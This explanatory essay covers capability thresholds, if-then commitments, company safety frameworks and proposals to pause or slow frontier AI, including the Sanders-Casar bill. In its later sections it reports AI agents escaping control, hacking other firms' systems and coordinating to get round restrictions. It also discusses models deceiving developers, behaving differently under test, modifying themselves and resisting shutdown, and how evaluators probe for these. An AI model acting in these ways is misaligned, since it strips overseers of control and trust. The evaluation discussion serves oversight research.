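# Pre-committed capability thresholds and the politics of slowing AI

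## What a capability threshold is and what political neutrality would mean

A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that calls for a stated response once a system reaches it, such as stronger protection against misuse, slower development or a complete halt. AI companies began publishing such thresholds in 2023, mostly to decide when a new model needs better protections. Some supporters also hope that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is, and who distrust one another's motives, might still agree in advance on a rule for slowing down. A slowdown under that rule, they hope, need not look like the project of one party or company.

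This hope arises because people tend to judge a call to slow AI by who makes it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of those companies, and the replies soon turned to him. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, sided with David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks had answered that the companies could stop without anyone's permission, and that their motives were not purely altruistic, since they face product-liability claims if their models enable a damaging cyberattack. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wanted nearly the opposite remedy, tougher government enforcement, but also distrusted Amodei. Karpf granted that Amodei believes what he writes,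 but held that every one of his proposals benefits Anthropic. Karpf expected readers to find responsible leadership in the essay if they think Amodei "the good AI guy", and more hucksterdom if they think him a huckster. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported a charge from China that the call was a "Cold War tactic".

The best-known earlier call for a pause set no capability threshold. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and the head of Stability AI, which trained its own models. No finding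 about what GPT-4 or its successors could do would have started the pause or called it off, so doubters and supporters had no shared observation to wait for.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries, uses "frontier AI" to mean systems at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do or how it behaves. A safeguard is a protective measure against harm, such as a filter on dangerous requests. A pause halts the training or release of more capable models until some condition holds, while pacing slows capability gains without halting them. Amodei said explicitly that companies would keep training under his plan, but would take long enough to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it.

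Even "pacing" covers different requests. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wanted society to have the option to slow development, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Amodei signed the statement and asked for a slowdown two months later.

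### The six parts of a trigger

A threshold is one part of a larger rule, called a trigger. A complete trigger specifies what evaluators measure, what level counts, who judges whether a model has reached it, what response follows, what ends the response, and how anyone may change the rule.

An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place, or work is delayed". *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one example in enough detail to show where each part is firm or soft. In that example, X is the ability to stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still want to, but a model with this ability would make expert advice available to anyone who could use the model.

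Evaluators want to measure uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing the dangerous task compared with other available help, such as a search engine or a textbook. The ideal experiment would give the model to one group of people without relevant expertise, withhold it from another, and compare how often each succeeds. Nobody can run this experiment, because success would mean producing and releasing a weapon. Evaluators instead use laboratory tasks with harmless materials, studies in which a human expert plays the part of a future model, and, most commonly when Karnofsky wrote, sets of questions about chemistry and biology. These questions are much easier than the task people worry about, so a poor score is decent evidence that a model is far from the threshold, but a good score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached it.

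Karnofsky sets the threshold at a "substantial chance" that the malicious user succeeds, and suggests in a note that this might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. Because the tests are imprecise, he also allows a company to act when results suggest that a model is close to having the dangerous ability. In practice, the rule has two thresholds, the dangerous ability itself and a lower level that the tests can detect, and somebody has to choose how far apart they are.

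At first, the developer tests its own model to judge whether it has crossed a threshold. Some company policies also involve the board of directors and include promises of outside audits. Karnofsky expects the scheme to succeed in the long run only if qualified auditors emerge and regulators back the commitments with law.

The developer may then offer the model to users only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from extracting the advice. It must also guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, well enough that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them, since anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither release nor even store the model. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

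The response determines the exit, since work resumes when the protections are ready. Karnofsky would also let an early, voluntary commitment release a company if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence instead called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. That proposal has an exit condition but no measured starting point, since the ban would apply from the outset.

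Karnofsky's example gives the least detail on how the threshold itself may be changed. He describes the whole enterprise as "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that many current tests could look ill-conceived after another year or two. That is a good reason to permit revision, but it doesn't settle who may revise the threshold, or whether they may do so while a model is approaching it. A company that can rewrite its threshold just as a model nears it has not committed itself to much. Companies do revise these policies in practice, and Anthropic's had reached version 2.2 by the time Bengio and colleagues tabulated it.

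### What company thresholds actually trigger

Triggers of this kind exist in frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which companies link capability thresholds to safeguards. Bengio and colleagues list twelve. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorts the required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASL). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold, Google's Frontier Safety Framework pairs capability levels with early-warning tests, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework has risk levels from moderate to critical. Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Cohere, xAI, Magic, Naver and G42 also have frameworks. Most of the twelve concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act or do research on their own. The frameworks differ considerably. For example, xAI uses scores on public benchmarks, while NVIDIA's risk scores mainly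 determine who inside the company must document and approve a model. Few frameworks set explicit numerical limits on risk, which are common in aviation and nuclear power.

Most of these thresholds are safeguard triggers. When a model crosses one, the company must add protections and may then continue. A pause trigger requires the company to stop work. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is a pause trigger because OpenAI has committed to halting further development until its safeguards meet a matching standard. Meta has also committed to stopping development at its own critical level.

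A safeguard trigger leads to a pause only if a company's protections aren't ready in time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, helped devise these policies. Writing on its behalf in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) explained that a company in this position halts further work on capabilities until its protections are ready. METR's comparison of the company policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, accordingly lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared components.

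This is roughly what happened in 2025. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers announced they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold. The developers then applied stronger safeguards as a precaution and released the models. These triggers worked more or less as written, but they did not produce a slowdown. The companies' willingness to adopt safeguard triggers is weak evidence that they, or anyone else, would accept a trigger whose main effect is to stop work.

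A compute threshold instead limits the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary steps of computer arithmetic. The 2023 letter was closer to this than to a capability threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) offered total training computation as a good proxy for power, in response to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. A pause could then apply to training runs above some amount of computation.

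A developer can estimate the amount of computation used in training before it starts, and two people who disagree about everything else can arrive at the same number. But computation matters only as a proxy for ability, and it has become a less reliable one. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including letting it use more computing power while it works on an answer. Two models trained with the same amount of computation may therefore differ widely in what they can do. Extra computation in training still helps, so the proxy still has some use. A capability threshold is based directly on the ability that people fear, but they can disagree about how to measure it.

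A policy can use both computation and capability tests. An early version of Anthropic's RSP, which Karnofsky quotes, required the company to retest its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly training computation adjusted for better methods. What Anthropic had to do then depended on the test results.

### Three senses of political neutrality

A capability threshold can be politically neutral in three senses, and in practice it may be neutral in one sense but not another. It is neutral in content if its terms favour no side, in authorship if the people who wrote it belong to no side, and in reception if people of all sides accept it as fair. A threshold based on a count of operations or a test of weapons advice doesn't mention a party or a company, but that alone doesn't make it neutral in all three senses.

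Karnofsky's adviser example is neutral in its content, but its authorship is a problem. Painter's argument for its even-handedness is that people who think dangerous capabilities are far off or fictional have no cause for complaint, because if they are right, the rule requires no intervention. It does still require testing, which is not free. Someone who expects the danger next year can accept the same rule. But Karnofsky discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. This doesn't weaken his argument, but it won't reassure a reader who already suspects the industry of writing its own rules.

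The content is also not fully neutral, because a rule can be neutral between forecasts and still burden some companies more than others, even though its wording is the same for all of them. When a developer publishes its weights, anyone can strip out the safeguards, so a rule that requires reliable refusal could forbid publication, while a competitor that keeps its weights private could add a filter and go on selling. Karnofsky accepts that such a rule might deprive the public of the large benefits of open models, and leaves the question open. Painter reports a similar worry that a company of 30 people might have to take all of them off research to meet the security requirements.

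The 2023 letter shows the reverse combination, with authorship more neutral than content. Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote it in consultation with AI experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several nonprofit groups. The Institute says that the other signatories took no part in writing it. The Institute was hardly neutral about AI risk, but it was reasonably neutral between the competing companies. The content was less neutral because the threshold was set exactly at OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI would have had to stop, while a company with a weaker model could have kept training until it caught up. When people worried that other countries would catch up, the Institute replied that six months is too short for that. This may well be true, but it concerns the size of the advantage, not who would have received it.

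Authors with no stake at all are hard to find, but the *International AI Safety Report* comes closer to that standard than most documents. It has advisers from dozens of governments and international bodies and makes no policy recommendations.

Reception is the sense of neutrality that matters most for a slowdown, and the one that drafting can do least to secure. One encouraging finding comes from *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of seven countries in which neither political ideology nor trust in government had any bearing on people's support for regulating AI. But the question was whether AI requires regulation in general, with no proposer named and no halt described, so the result is weak evidence of how people would react to a particular trigger once it began to harm someone's interests.

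Amodei's plan was fairly even-handed but met a hostile reception. Its first step would put embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, inside every frontier company on the same terms. Karpf replied that Amodei favours the testing and auditing that Anthropic already practises, and that assessors working alongside far better-paid employees would end up applying for jobs at the companies they assessed. Sacks, whose objection the Washington Free Beacon endorsed, saw the wider plan for coordination between companies as an attempt to form a cartel. Their hostility is only weak evidence about how a rule that rivals and critics had agreed on years before would fare, because both men were answering a chief executive who wanted a slowdown now.

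## The case for agreeing in advance on when to slow down

Supporters of capability thresholds want to settle the terms of a slowdown before anyone has to decide whether to trust the person asking for one. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made this case in *We're Not Ready* (2023) while helping to persuade AI companies to adopt the first such policies.

Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, at somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if developers build sufficiently advanced systems soon and on roughly the current path. He wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once. Companies would stop making general improvements to AI, and manufacturers would stop building more of the hardware most important for large training runs. Work might later resume in small steps with further pauses between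 them, and he thought it plausible that the whole process should take decades.

Karnofsky doubted that he could build a big coalition for an immediate pause. Some people find the dangers remote or ridiculous. Others think the dangers may be close but expect protective research to keep up, and think this research needs more capable models. Others accept that the dangers are close but consider them fairly small, and care more about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. Karnofsky argued that all of these people should be willing to support a promise to pause under stated conditions. If so, conditional pausing could attract a much broader consensus than an immediate pause, and that consensus would make well-designed, well-enforced regulation easier to get.

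Karnofsky wanted a modest agreement. People who accept that a certain ability would justify a pause can still accept other reasons for one, and he expected them to revise the conditions later. He thought the most valuable step was to agree that a pause needs preparation at all. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for about this much. Its text, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, sets no conditions for using its "option to buy time". A modest first step is easier to accept, but doubters have some reason for caution because its advocates openly expect to add more conditions.

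Karnofsky also thought that whether a pause does any good depends partly on how broad its support is. He imagined a US law that stopped training runs above a compute threshold set at about the level of the best existing models. With broad public support, he thought this would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined. He thought a pause would be bad if it were made by executive order, unevenly enforced, and likely to be overturned by the next party in power. Hardware and algorithms would keep improving during a short or poorly enforced pause, so progress could be extraordinarily fast once it ended, and the public might conclude that the advocates had raised a false alarm. He had little confidence in either judgment, but if he was right, a pause supported by only one party may be worse than none.

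METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) made a similar case a little earlier, using the name RSP for any such company policy. METR hoped to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry. It added the proviso "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" and admitted that nobody could yet be sure of building tests that catch early warning signs without constant false alarms. A month later, METR edited the page because some readers feared that people would see a conditional pause as a good substitute for an immediate global one.

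### Agreeing before anyone knows who will pay

The case for agreeing in advance draws on two older ideas. The first is self-binding. Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to steer towards the Sirens once he hears them. A company may likewise expect that once it has a profitable model, it will find reasons to release it. The second idea concerns fairness. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people can agree more easily on general rules than on particular decisions. Because they don't know which side of a future decision they will be on, they have a selfish reason to choose a rule they could tolerate from either side.

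How well this applies to AI depends on how uncertain each party is about the burden it would bear. If legislators agree on a trigger several years before it fires, they can't know which party will be in power when it does, and so whose economic record the slowdown will hurt. Companies can predict rather more. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky expected a small number of developers to build the most capable models of the next generation, and those developers could guess that a trigger would probably stop them first. Governments can also guess how a slowdown would affect them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) put the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and thought that what each government wants from an agreement may depend sensitively on that gap.

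Early agreement addresses suspicion between political parties better than suspicion between companies or countries. In June 2026, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions (Quartz, 2026).

### The same proposal from two directions

Some of the best-known AI researchers have asked governments to write triggers into law. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for policies that "automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". The 25 authors, who included four at Chinese universities and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, argued that governments need to be ready for sudden breakthroughs even though people disagree about whether any are coming. Strict requirements would take effect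 automatically if AI advances quickly and relax if progress slows.

An automatic trigger matters because a legislature that waits for the capability to appear has to debate the danger, the remedy and everyone's motives while the technology is advancing. If the trigger were already law, legislators would only have to debate whether the capability had appeared. The authors wanted governments to be able to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, and to halt it in response to worrying abilities until adequate protections are ready. They saw company if-then commitments as a stopgap until such regulation exists.

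Bengio, Hinton and colleagues made a similar point about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system keeps risk within acceptable limits. They proposed requiring developers to produce them, as makers of aircraft and medical devices already do. It is easier to show that a system is safe when it can't do much, so the requirement will stay fairly light if the doubters are right. They offered no evidence that doubters or legislatures would accept it.

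Researchers who were more worried about premature regulation made a similar proposal in 2024, when the AI field was arguing over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence, and that the compute thresholds in American and European rules had no solid evidence behind them. But they also asked researchers and policymakers to write a blueprint that matches possible findings, such as a particular model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. People who disagreed about how much AI will increase the likelihood of large cyberattacks, for instance, could still agree on what to do if evidence of an increase appeared.

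A writer in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, noted that this blueprint closely resembles if-then commitments, and that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted catastrophic risk and had criticised SB 1047. The writer called the approach "worldview-agnostic", for much the same reason that Painter gave for its even-handedness. The writer also argued that if people who say they want evidence refuse to name any finding that would move them, others may fairly wonder whether they want regulation at all. A trigger can be useful even if it never fires, because setting one makes people on both sides say what would change their minds.

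Two groups with different worries arrived at much the same structure, which is some evidence for Karnofsky's claim, although the groups overlapped a little, since the computer scientist Dawn Song signed both documents. Their agreement, however, was on the form of a rule. Bommasani and colleagues set four milestones, ending with the blueprint itself. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) called these "extremely easy to agree with" but "unworkably vague", since nobody could tell when anyone had met them. Existing reports arguably met them already.

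An expert survey has the same weakness. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for developers to halt in response to dangerous test results, reports that 93 percent of the 51 experts surveyed thought companies trying to build general AI should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. Each expert could decide what "sufficiently" meant, so those who agreed that companies should pause could still disagree widely about when.

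### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows why a trigger can appeal to people who disagree about an immediate pause. Let p be a person's estimate of the chance that the dangerous capability arrives, H the harm avoided by slowing once it has arrived, and C the value lost by slowing. Suppose everyone puts H at 10 and C at 2, in the same unit. An immediate pause loses C whether or not the capability arrives and avoids H only if it does, so its expected value is pH − C, or 10p − 2. A perfect trigger fires in time if the capability arrives and never fires otherwise, so its expected value is p(H − C), or 8p.

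A worried person who puts p at 0.6 values an immediate pause at 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4 and the trigger at 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. A doubter who puts p at 0.05 values the immediate pause at −1.5 and the trigger at 0.4. They would vote on opposite sides of a proposal to pause now, but both would accept the trigger and prefer it to the pause.

The trigger is better than an immediate pause by (1 − p)C, the expected cost of pausing for a capability that never comes. This saving is 0.8 for the worried person and 1.9 for the doubter, so the doubter gains more from switching to the trigger. With these figures, an immediate pause is worthwhile only to people who put p above C/H, or 20 percent, while the perfect trigger is worthwhile at any p above zero.

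Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gave a rough idea of what H and C might contain. He proposed that a capability should call for costly safeguards only if they reduce the expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying beneficial uses. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. He also subtracted the damage that society would prevent anyway. For example, a model that is good at fraud might lead banks to improve their fraud detection after the first incidents, before the losses became very large.

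### Where the agreement runs out

The calculation worked because the two people disagreed only about p. For someone who puts H at 1 and C at 2, a perfect trigger is worth −p, which is negative whenever p is above zero. Better forecasts won't help. The more certain this person is that the capability is coming, the less they like the trigger, because they expect to lose 2 to avoid losing 1. Someone who accepts that H is 10 but puts C at 12, perhaps because a slowdown would let a rival country take the lead, will also refuse.

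This is a problem for Karnofsky's list of people who ought to agree. Those who think the danger is remote have a low p, so they can accept the trigger. Those who expect protections to keep up can sign because they don't expect to have to stop. But people who think the risks are small and the race with other countries is more important may well have a low H and a high C, and for them a conditional pause is only a less likely version of something they oppose. An escape clause might lower C enough to persuade some of them to sign, but it would also weaken the promise.

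Evaluators also can't settle the value of H by testing a model. Karnofsky expected any such commitment to depend heavily on judgment calls about likelihood and tolerance of risk. He wanted input from the general public because deciding which catastrophes justify costly safeguards involves value judgments. He also thought that if-then commitments suit discrete catastrophes better than harms that build up through many smaller incidents. Someone who mainly fears harms that build up gradually may get little from even a trigger that works well.

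Real triggers depend on imperfect tests. Let d be the detection rate, the chance that the trigger fires if the capability has arrived, and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that it fires if the capability has not. If a false alarm brings the same loss C as any other slowdown, the trigger is worth pd(H − C) − (1 − p)fC. With d at 0.9 and the original H and C, the doubter expects to gain 0.36 from correct alarms and lose 1.9f to false ones. The expected loss exceeds the expected gain once f passes about 19 percent.

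That allowance is smaller than it may sound, because f covers the whole life of the rule and developers test one model after another. If each test has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, ten tests have about an 18 percent chance of producing at least one. Stronger doubters, the people a trigger is supposed to win over, tolerate even less risk of a false alarm and so need better tests. Someone who puts p at 1 percent refuses once f passes about 4 percent.

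The worried person has different reasons to leave. Even with no false alarms, this person prefers an immediate pause if the test catches fewer than about 83 percent of real crossings. Karnofsky made a similar concession in *If-Then Commitments*, writing that it will probably never be possible to rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, so the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

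One response is to make the trigger more sensitive. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked for large safety margins because tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably show that a model lacks it. A margin catches more real crossings but usually raises more false alarms. Suppose it raises d from 0.9 to 0.99 and f from 0.1 to 0.3. The table shows the value of each policy to the worried person, the doubter and someone who agrees with the worried person about likelihood but puts H at 1.

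| Person | Immediate pause | Perfect trigger | Trigger with d = 0.9, f = 0.1 | Trigger with d = 0.99, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried (p = 0.6, H = 10) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 4.24 | 4.51 |
| Doubter (p = 0.05, H = 10) | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Expects little harm (p = 0.6, H = 1) | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.62 | −0.83 |

The margin makes the rule more attractive to the worried person and turns the doubter against it. A perfect trigger would let them put aside their disagreement about likelihood, but with a fallible one, that disagreement returns when they choose how sensitive to make the test. They may still find a setting that both accept, as the figures in the fourth column show, but they have to bargain over it, and each has to trust the evaluators who report how often the test goes wrong.

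The drawbacks of slowing down also depend on how long the slowdown lasts. METR suggested that a policy might commit a company to an indefinite pause if its AI could cause human extinction or automate AI research, because adequate protections could require scientific advances that nobody can schedule. Finke pointed out that governments making an international agreement need to agree on why they are limiting AI, as well as on the limit itself, to recognise when it is safe to relax it. One government may fear engineered pandemics and another unemployment, so they could start a slowdown together and still disagree about whether the problem is solved.

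Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none set precise conditions for ending the whole agreement. He recommended a fixed period of limits, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Governments could then begin before agreeing on how the limits would end, but they couldn't yet estimate the cost, C, that they were accepting. If that uncertainty led the doubter to put C at 8 instead of 2, a perfect trigger would still be worth 0.1. But with a test that catches 90 percent of real crossings, the doubter would refuse if the false-alarm rate were above about 1 percent.

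## The case for slowing down now instead of waiting for a trigger

Waiting for a trigger is attractive only while the dangerous ability probably hasn't arrived. Suppose again that slowing down avoids a harm of 10 and costs 2. Someone who is 95 percent sure that the ability is already here values an immediate pause at 7.5. A trigger that catches 90 percent of real crossings and has a 10 percent false-alarm rate is worth only 6.83 to them, even if nobody loses time arguing about the test results. A perfect trigger would be worth 7.6, barely more than an immediate pause.

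### Conditions that people might have written in 2020

Some advocates of a pause want AI companies to act as if they had signed an if-then commitment in 2020, which the advocates call a retroactive if-then commitment. It might well have required developers to stop once a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. By the advocates' count, models have since met or come close to meeting every condition that a 2020 commitment would plausibly have listed. Under the proposal, companies would stop until safety researchers agreed on the necessary protections and the companies had fully applied them. The advocates concede that it is debatable whether models have met some of the conditions, but think a company should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof.

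The evidence for this argument is what models have actually done. Its weakness is that nobody committed to the conditions in advance, so a person who writes the list today can choose ones that models have already met. Someone in 2020 might also have chosen conditions badly by assuming that any model capable of deception would be far more dangerous than the first ones turned out to be. That is a fair reply, but it is also a problem for supporters of triggers. If well-informed people would have chosen badly in 2020, conditions written in 2026 may be no better, and a condition that people revise each time a model meets it will never slow development.

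Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has made a similar argument based on promises that companies did write down. *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (Axios, 2026) reports that he sent a letter in August 2026 asking the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, citing their own statements that they would stop if their systems became too risky to control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, his office cited Meta's and OpenAI's promises to halt development and a similar one that Anthropic made in 2023. All three companies had recently acknowledged that their AI systems had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. In one incident, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders's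 office concluded that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its word, although OpenAI had slowed the release of its newest model, Astra, a week before the letter.

These incidents are good evidence that the companies' controls failed, but weaker evidence that the companies had met their own conditions for stopping. OpenAI, for example, promised to halt at its "Critical" capability threshold, and an agent can escape from a poorly secured test without reaching that level. Each company also judges for itself whether it has met its own conditions. People still dispute whether Anthropic broke its promise when it later rewrote its policy.

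### Did conditional commitments crowd out direct limits?

Oliver Habryka, a longtime organiser in the AI safety community, thinks conditional commitments did harm by drawing people away from more direct work. In a 2026 retrospective, Habryka recalled that the community had faced a choice about three years earlier. Some people wanted to tell policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast, and to press for rules that would affect companies immediately, such as limits on training computation. Others wanted to develop tests that could show when a commitment should take effect, and to work with companies and governments on what they would then do. Habryka estimates that about 60 percent of the community's talent and funding went to tests and commitments.

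Habryka thinks advocates should have pressed for legal liability, moratoriums on data centres, taxes on AI chips and other measures that slow progress gradually. He never considered a worldwide stop feasible in 2023. He also thinks advocates should have told policymakers directly that AI might cause human extinction. In his experience, nearly every policymaker who thinks seriously about this danger concludes that preventing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is the top priority.

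The figure of 60 percent is an impression, and others in the field disputed it. Habryka first suggested that most of Anthropic's safety work in 2024 and 2025 revolved around its RSP, then lowered his estimate to perhaps 15 or 20 percent after Karnofsky objected. A METR employee said that only two or three of its staff had come from full-time technical safety jobs. A critic answered that many more had spent years around the field and would probably have joined a related project instead. None of this shows how many of METR's staff would have pressed for direct limits if they hadn't joined.

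Karnofsky accepted part of the criticism, writing that political will to slow AI had fallen well short of his hopes and that some of the founding hopes for company policies now looked untenable. But he thought the same evidence counted even more heavily against campaigns for an immediate pause. He had seen governments use compute thresholds to decide who must report to them, but almost no interest in limiting the size of training runs. Meanwhile, testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching protections had changed how companies behave. He also saw significant traces of this practice in SB 53, a California law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, and in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

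Habryka read the political record differently from Karnofsky. He pointed to the liability provisions in SB 1047, members of Congress who wanted a moratorium on data centres, and the EU's AI Act, which imposes duties on developers whether or not a model has shown a particular ability. He knew of no plausible proposal for tying a law to a capability test. Both men cite real activity, but in none of their examples has a government made a company stop. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, Congress has not passed a moratorium, and the rules Karnofsky cites mostly concern testing and disclosure.

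Karnofsky also argued that a global pause in 2023 would have achieved little. Compared with a pause at the point where Anthropic's original policy implied one, it would have deprived researchers of many chances to study alignment and hardly reduced the risk of catastrophe. This judgment is counterfactual, but Habryka's own preferred timing isn't very different. He would have chosen to halt when AI reached roughly the abilities he expected it to have in early 2027. He valued an earlier pause mainly because it would make later ones more likely. Much of their disagreement is therefore about when to start asking for a pause. Habryka thinks a government will be able to stop AI at the right moment only if people have been demanding limits for years beforehand.

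### Whose tolerance for risk

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, objects to companies choosing their own conditions. Voluntary commitments based on a company's own risk tolerance are "not how this works in any other industry", he said in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is a little too strong, since American makers of dietary supplements, for example, generally don't need government approval before they sell a product. But Casar is right about aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose makers can't decide for themselves how much danger the public should accept.

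His comparison is a good argument against letting companies write the rules, but a poor one against conditional rules, because regulators of aircraft and reactors use thresholds all the time. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted governments to write the triggers for AI too. Casar's point supports an immediate pause only if companies should also wait while the government writes its rules, which is what he and Sanders have proposed.

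### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, and the two depend on different measurements.

The permanent ban applies to superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined this as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covered any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a stricter test in the later bill text, which requires a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Under the earlier wording, a regulator might have had to decide whether a product already on sale was illegal. OpenAI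 released Astra the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as people.

The bill's temporary pause would start immediately and apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a compute threshold that developers passed long ago. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second can reach it in about 29 days, and outside estimates put even GPT-4 above it. The pause is also similar to the limit on training runs for which Karnofsky had seen almost no appetite, though one bill from two progressives doesn't prove him wrong. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill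 was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, but noted that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it.

The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The department would also monitor systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of those capabilities. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, in part because a domestic ban would not bind developers elsewhere.

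### The bill's own capability thresholds

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sponsors' press release also lists subverting shutdown commands as an ability the bill would forbid. Each item is a capability threshold because it attaches a consequence to an ability. The consequence isn't entirely clear, though, since Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign, which is much milder than a ban.

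Weapons uplift is the item evaluators know best how to test, but a regulator would still have to decide how much uplift is too much, and for whom. A model that saves a trained chemist an afternoon is very different from one that guides a beginner through every step. The regulator would also have to decide whether to test the model with or without its safeguards. If it is tested without them, the ban could cover models that companies released under stronger safeguards in 2025.

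Deception is hard to use as a threshold. Any fluent chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked, so a rule against models that can deceive would ban almost all of them. A narrower rule might cover only models that mislead their developers without being told to. Evaluators could test for this by giving a model a reason to hide something and seeing whether it does. An honest answer would be only weak evidence that the model is below the threshold, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

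Whether a system can modify its own functions depends partly on what its owner lets it access. A coding agent that edits its saved instructions changes its own future behaviour, but few people would call that a step towards superintelligence. A model that successfully retrains itself is more worrying. Evaluators could test for this by giving a model a copy of its own weights and some computing power, and a rule could state exactly what the model must achieve to pass. But unless the rule also fixed the level of access, the same model might fail in one company's product and pass in another's.

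Shutdown is simpler to test. An evaluator gives the model a task, orders it to stop halfway through, and records whether it interferes. The hard part is deciding how rare interference must be. If a model obeys in all 300 independent trials, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident only that it disobeys less than about 1 percent of the time under those conditions. At a rate near 1 percent, a system that receives millions of instructions could disobey tens of thousands of them.

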